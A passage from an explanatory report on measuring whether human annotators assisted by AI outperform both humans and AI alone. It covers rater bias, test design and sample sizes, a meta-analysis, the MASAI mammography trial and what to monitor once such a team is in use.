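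### Confirmation bias

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that human psychology limits all such help to raters. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, so a rater who knows that a model is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model that they knew to be right most of the time, and answered again. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half the people also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. They did better than the others when the model was wrong,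 although this comparison was not part of the original plan.

The second study gave people far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read a GPT-4 answer, again right 75% of the time, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

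People can fail to beat the model without being biased. Someone who knows nothing about Lojban and has good reason to think the model is right three times out of four should usually follow it, and always following it would have scored 75%. The rise in confidence in wrong answers is better evidence of bias, though misleading web pages could also have caused it. The studies do show that a diligent person with a search engine may add nothing to a model's answer on an unfamiliar subject.

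Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment with a more optimistic result, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and unaided people. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer the experiment's factual questions correctly. The successful participants may just have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people already know.

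The DeepMind experiments suggest that showing raters evidence without the assistant's verdict is a partial remedy, since it keeps the assistant's opinion from swaying them. Raters still have to read the answer they are rating, and it may sway them by being fluent and confidently worded even when it is wrong.

### Finding raters' weak spots without trusted answers

Complementary tuning starts by measuring which errors people make. This requires trusted answers, which are becoming scarce for checking AI output. For example, an assistant tuned to the DeepMind study's reference labels would learn not to flag any error that most of the trained raters had missed. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they expect expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and note that there may already be no good source of them for moral questions.

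Planting errors avoids part of the difficulty, because whoever inserts a bug knows where it is. McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural errors that raters had already caught, but these are a poor substitute because they were generally easier for people to find. A designer can plant several kinds of error, see which ones raters miss most often, and set the critic to report those kinds more readily.

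To train CriticGPT, researchers asked contractors to insert bugs that an earlier critic had missed at least once in three attempts, so the data concentrated on the critic's weaknesses rather than people's. For complementary tuning, it would make more sense to keep the bugs that other contractors overlook. Even then, people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and planted bugs differ from the ones models make. Contractors agreed with one another less often when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

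## Testing whether the team is better

An assistant designed around the annotators' measured weaknesses may still fail to improve the labels, so the organisers need to test it with the people who will use it. The test compares the annotators alone, the assistant alone, and the two together.

### The three-way test

1. Draw the test items from the real workload, so that positives are as common as they are at work. Keep a separate batch for choosing thresholds.
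2. Have every annotator label some items unaided, and sort the annotators into skill groups by their scores.
3. Within each group, choose at random who gets the assistant. The others carry on without it over the same period, so that the organisers don't mistake practice for help from the AI.
4. Run the AI alone on the items that the assisted annotators label.
5. Compare accuracy, TPR, TNR and time per item, for the whole staff and for each skill group.

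Separate miss and false-alarm rates show whether an assistant tuned to catch misses does so, and how many false alarms it adds. Time matters because people can also become more accurate by working longer. If assisted annotators take 25% longer, a fair comparison is with unaided annotators who spend the same extra time on second opinions.

Testing every arrangement on the same items ensures that none does better because it happened to get easier ones. A trial whose abstract is hosted by France's Institut national du cancer did this with the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every image. In the other, an AI cleared the low-risk images by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help, which reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

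### Which AI to compare with

The AI-alone score should come from the most accurate AI that the organisers could use, which may not be the version they tuned for teamwork. The earlier detector with a d' of 1.35 shows why:

| Half the vessels stalled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Volunteer alone | 66.0% |
| AI at the high-TPR threshold (TPR 95%, TNR 38%) | 66.7% |
| Volunteer with that AI, using ideal criteria | 72.8% |
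| Same AI at the balanced threshold | 75.0% |

If the organisers compare the team only with the assistant it used, they will report that the team beat both members by at least six points. But they could have got better labels by moving the threshold back and using the AI's labels directly.

The mistake can be larger when positives are less common. In the ordinary Stall Catchers game, volunteers with the high-TPR assistant would score 79%, higher than either would alone. But a model with the same d' set for high TNR would score 87% on its own, and even calling every vessel "flowing" would score 80%.

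Published gains can shrink in the same way. In the picture-sorting experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, the team with the confidence-weighted AI scored eight points higher than that AI alone, but only two points higher than the ordinary AI alone. The face-marking team with the zealous assistant passes the stricter test, since its F1 was also higher than that of the restrained assistant, the more accurate of the two.

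"Most accurate" here means best on whatever the organisers are trying to improve. If they count a missed stall as ten times as bad as a check, they should also set the AI-alone threshold to minimise the sum of missed stalls and checks, weighted that way.

Ferrario notes that comparing a team's average performance with that of its better member can overstate complementarity, because the team may still get an important item wrong when one member had it right. He accepts that the average may be enough for large-scale, lower-stakes work where the real alternative is using one member for everything. Much annotation is work of this kind.

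### How large the test must be

Suppose the AI alone is right on 75% of items and the team on 78%. A test at the usual 5% significance level has at least an 80% chance of detecting this 3-point difference if the standard error of the difference is at most 3 / 2.8, or 1.07 points. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) If the AI and the team label different items, each must label about 3,130.

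Labelling the same items takes fewer, because items on which both are right or both wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that only the team is right on 11.5% of items and only the AI on 8.5%. Then

Items = 2.8² × (0.20 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,730

With yes/no labels, the organisers need trusted answers only for the roughly 350 items on which the two final labels differ. They would need more trusted answers to estimate each accuracy separately.

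This calculation treats every label as independent, but some annotators are better than others. To learn about annotators in general, the organisers need enough people as well as enough items:

People = 2.8² × (B² + W² / m) / 0.03²

Here B is the standard deviation of the annotators' true leads over the AI, W² is the variance of the result on a single item for one annotator, and m is the number of items each person labels. Suppose B is 8 points and W² is 0.193. If each person labels 40 different items, the test needs 98 people and about 3,900 items in total. With 200 items each, it still needs 64 people, so extra labels from the same people are a poor substitute for more people. An employer who only wants to know about the present staff can ignore B and needs about 1,700 items in total.

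Comparing two assistants takes more people, because each annotator's gain is uncertain. In Stall Catchers, with roughly 19 volunteers per group, the difference between two groups' gains had a standard error of about 3.5 points. Reducing that to 1.07 points would take about 205 volunteers per assistant. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to compare assisted people with the model alone, which gave them an 85% chance of detecting a lead of a fifth of a standard deviation. With four questions per person, a lead of that size is at least four percentage points.

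Only stalled vessels count towards detecting a three-point rise in TPR. At the same rate of disagreement, the organisers need about 1,730 of them, which means about 8,700 vessels in total if 20% are stalled, or 173,000 if 1% are.

### The evidence from 106 experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all with separate scores for the human, the AI and the team. To put different outcomes on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

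| Team compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better member, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better member, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better member, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

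In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, as in most labelling, while creation tasks involve open-ended work such as producing text or images. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The overall figure depends heavily on which pairs researchers chose to study. If the human had been the better member in half the results, the average would have been about −0.04 instead of −0.23. Recchia and colleagues note that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

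Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

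The dominance trap explains part of the split. If errors were independent, then when only one member was right, it would be the AI in 69% of cases for hotels but only 39% for birds. On the same assumption, the teams chose the right answer in about 60% of these cases for hotels and 86% for birds, so people also seem to have chosen better between the two answers when they knew the subject.

The meta-analysis shows that giving people an AI's advice is not enough to produce complementarity. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The meta-analysis can't show whether complementary tuning works, because the reviewers did not record how each AI's errors were balanced or how much those errors overlapped with people's.

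Two features of the comparison work in opposite directions. Each experiment used its own AI as the comparator, so a team could count as a success by beating a model weaker than others available. But taking the higher of two measured scores slightly overstates the better member's performance when the two are close, because luck partly determines which score is higher.

### Later reviews

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and code new experiments, this time including only those that tested generative AI. By October 26, 2026, the review covered 420 papers and 1,955 results. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the experiments that the reviewers flagged as outliers, the second effect was g = −0.20.

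Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included an AI-alone score, so most research on generative AI still can't show whether the team did better than the AI alone. Teams did better relative to both people alone and AI alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this pattern comes from comparing different experiments and may have other causes. The review excludes simple classifiers and simulated assistants, so its findings don't cover experiments like the one in Stall Catchers.

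*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors. In randomised trials, AI helped them detect cancers on mammograms and growths during colonoscopy. It did not help in the one trial of open-ended diagnosis, where doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The detection trials mostly compared doctors with and without AI, so the contrast between detection and diagnosis is about whether AI improves on doctors working alone. It doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams do worse than their better member on decision tasks.

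### An inventory game with an AI-alone arm

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearer successes. In a classroom, 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly decided how much stock to order. Demand could change suddenly, and some orders never arrived. Each person was to play three rounds, each with a different product and a different form of help. The score was profit on a standardised scale.

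| Who decided | Advice available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| AI | Formula | 0.482 |
| AI | Formula, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula and AI | **0.534** |

People who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning beat the better baseline by about 10% (p = 0.0001). They often helped by noticing something the AI had missed, such as a lost order that the formula still counted as on its way.

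The experiment included an AI-alone arm, with 100 runs for each product, but the AI was Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. A stronger model might have closed the gap. Even the players in the "human alone" arm had some help, because they saw the formula's advice. The experiment used only three products, so it gives better evidence that the result holds for other players than that it holds for other stock problems.

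A team average can also beat both baselines even if no player beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half the players would score 0.40 alone, half would score 0.60, and the AI scores 0.50. Both baselines are then 0.50. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the team average is 0.55.

Baek and colleagues checked for this by estimating the players' average lead over the better of their own score and the AI's. The lead was 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 for the three products, and only the first was distinguishable from zero. The three average about 0.02, well below the headline gain of 0.05. Luck in a single game inflates the better of the two scores, so the true lead may be larger.

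Nobody played the same product both with and without the AI, so the researchers could not identify which players benefited, but they could calculate the minimum share who did. For example, if the better of the two baselines was at or below some score for 70% of players, but the team score was at or below it for only 30%, at least 40% of players must have gained. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players beat both baselines, depending on the product.

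### The MASAI screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI in normal screening at four sites in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores throughout but were told to turn on the AI's marks only at the end of a reading. They were also told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

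The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
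| Women recalled without cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| TPR | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| TNR | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no detectable rise in false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial recruited 100,000 women so that it could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it met that goal.

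MASAI had no AI-alone arm, so it shows that radiologists with AI outperformed standard double reading but not whether they outperformed the AI alone. It also tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't separate the benefit of the marks from that of the scores and the division of work. Reconstructing an AI-alone result would be difficult, because women to whom the AI gave high scores but whom the radiologists did not recall had no biopsy.

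That missing comparison matters because AI can now read mammograms well by itself. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, the AI detected 54.1% and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The AI's TNR was 94.3% and the reader's was 95.2%.

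However, an AI's score when working alone in one place is a poor guide to its score in another. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies using the AUC, the chance that an AI scores a random cancer above a random healthy case. The average AUC was 0.89, but they estimate that it could be between 0.73 and 0.96 in a new setting. They support using AI as a second reader or to sort cases, and recommend testing it locally before use.

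### What to monitor in use

A team that passes its test may stop being the best arrangement as the items, the model or the annotators change.

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Positives become rarer or more common | The share of flagged items moves, and a checked random sample confirms a new prevalence | Recalculate the threshold |
| An update moves the model's errors | The new version fails stored test items that the old one got right, especially ones annotators often miss | Keep the old version until the new one has a suitable threshold and passes a short team test |
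| Annotators improve | Their scores rise on regular unaided batches | Measure their weak spots again and retune the assistant |
| Annotators lose skill | Their scores fall on those batches | Schedule more unaided work, or show advice only after a first answer |
| The AI leaves people little to add | Correct overrides no longer outnumber wrong ones | Use the AI's labels directly, and move people to items where they still help |

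The share of flagged items is a useful early warning of a change in prevalence because the organisers can measure it without trusted labels. With the high-TPR assistant, it would fall from 70% to 55% if the share of stalled vessels fell from 50% to 20%. But the share of flagged items can also change when prevalence hasn't. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI silently alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London, with thresholds based on images from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

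After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had before, so the thresholds were the problem, rather than its ability to tell them apart. The type of scanner may matter too, because in the older data the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% on an older one. Results also varied a lot from week to week, and the 73 cancers among 9,266 women were too few to track the true positive rate over short periods.

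A model update can raise accuracy and still harm the team. Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 90% to 92% by fixing errors on 5% of the items and introducing errors on another 3%. If annotators have learned to trust the assistant on that 3%, they may accept the new errors. The stored test items should therefore include annotators' unaided answers, so that the organisers can recalculate two measures that Shi and colleagues define. "Opportunity" is the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and "risk" is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. A team that chooses between its members' answers can beat its better member's accuracy by at most the smaller of these two shares.

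People's skills can improve or decline over time. The DeepMind fact-checkers improved with practice, while the face annotators who had used the restrained assistant were slower than the other groups after it was removed. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. It was a single before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

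People may also keep their skills but stop applying them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A batch annotated without the AI would not reveal this problem. Organisers can detect it by planting wrong advice in the normal work and checking whether annotators start to accept it more often or spend less time on it.

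### When the AI keeps improving

Stronger AI reduces the number of errors that people can correct and makes those errors harder to pick out. The next table shows this for a person who is right 66% of the time and whose errors are independent of the AI's:

| AI accuracy | Items only the person gets right | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 6.6% | 82% |
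| 98% | 1.3% | 96% |

The middle column shows the most the person could add by always choosing the better of the two answers. When the model is 98% accurate, a three-point gain is impossible, and any override is probably a mistake unless she has unusually good evidence.

Some tasks have already reached this point. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their tests of combined answers because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it, while the raters' majority vote scored 81.7%.

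Small gains also take more items to confirm. If the team's labels differ from the AI's on 2% of items and the team is half a point more accurate, a test needs about 6,300 items, compared with 1,730 for the three-point gain. The organisers should repeat the AI-alone comparison whenever a substantially better model becomes available, even if the assistant hasn't changed. If the new model's labels are better than the team's, the organisers can have people check only a random sample of its labels and the kinds of item where that sample shows it still makes errors people can catch.
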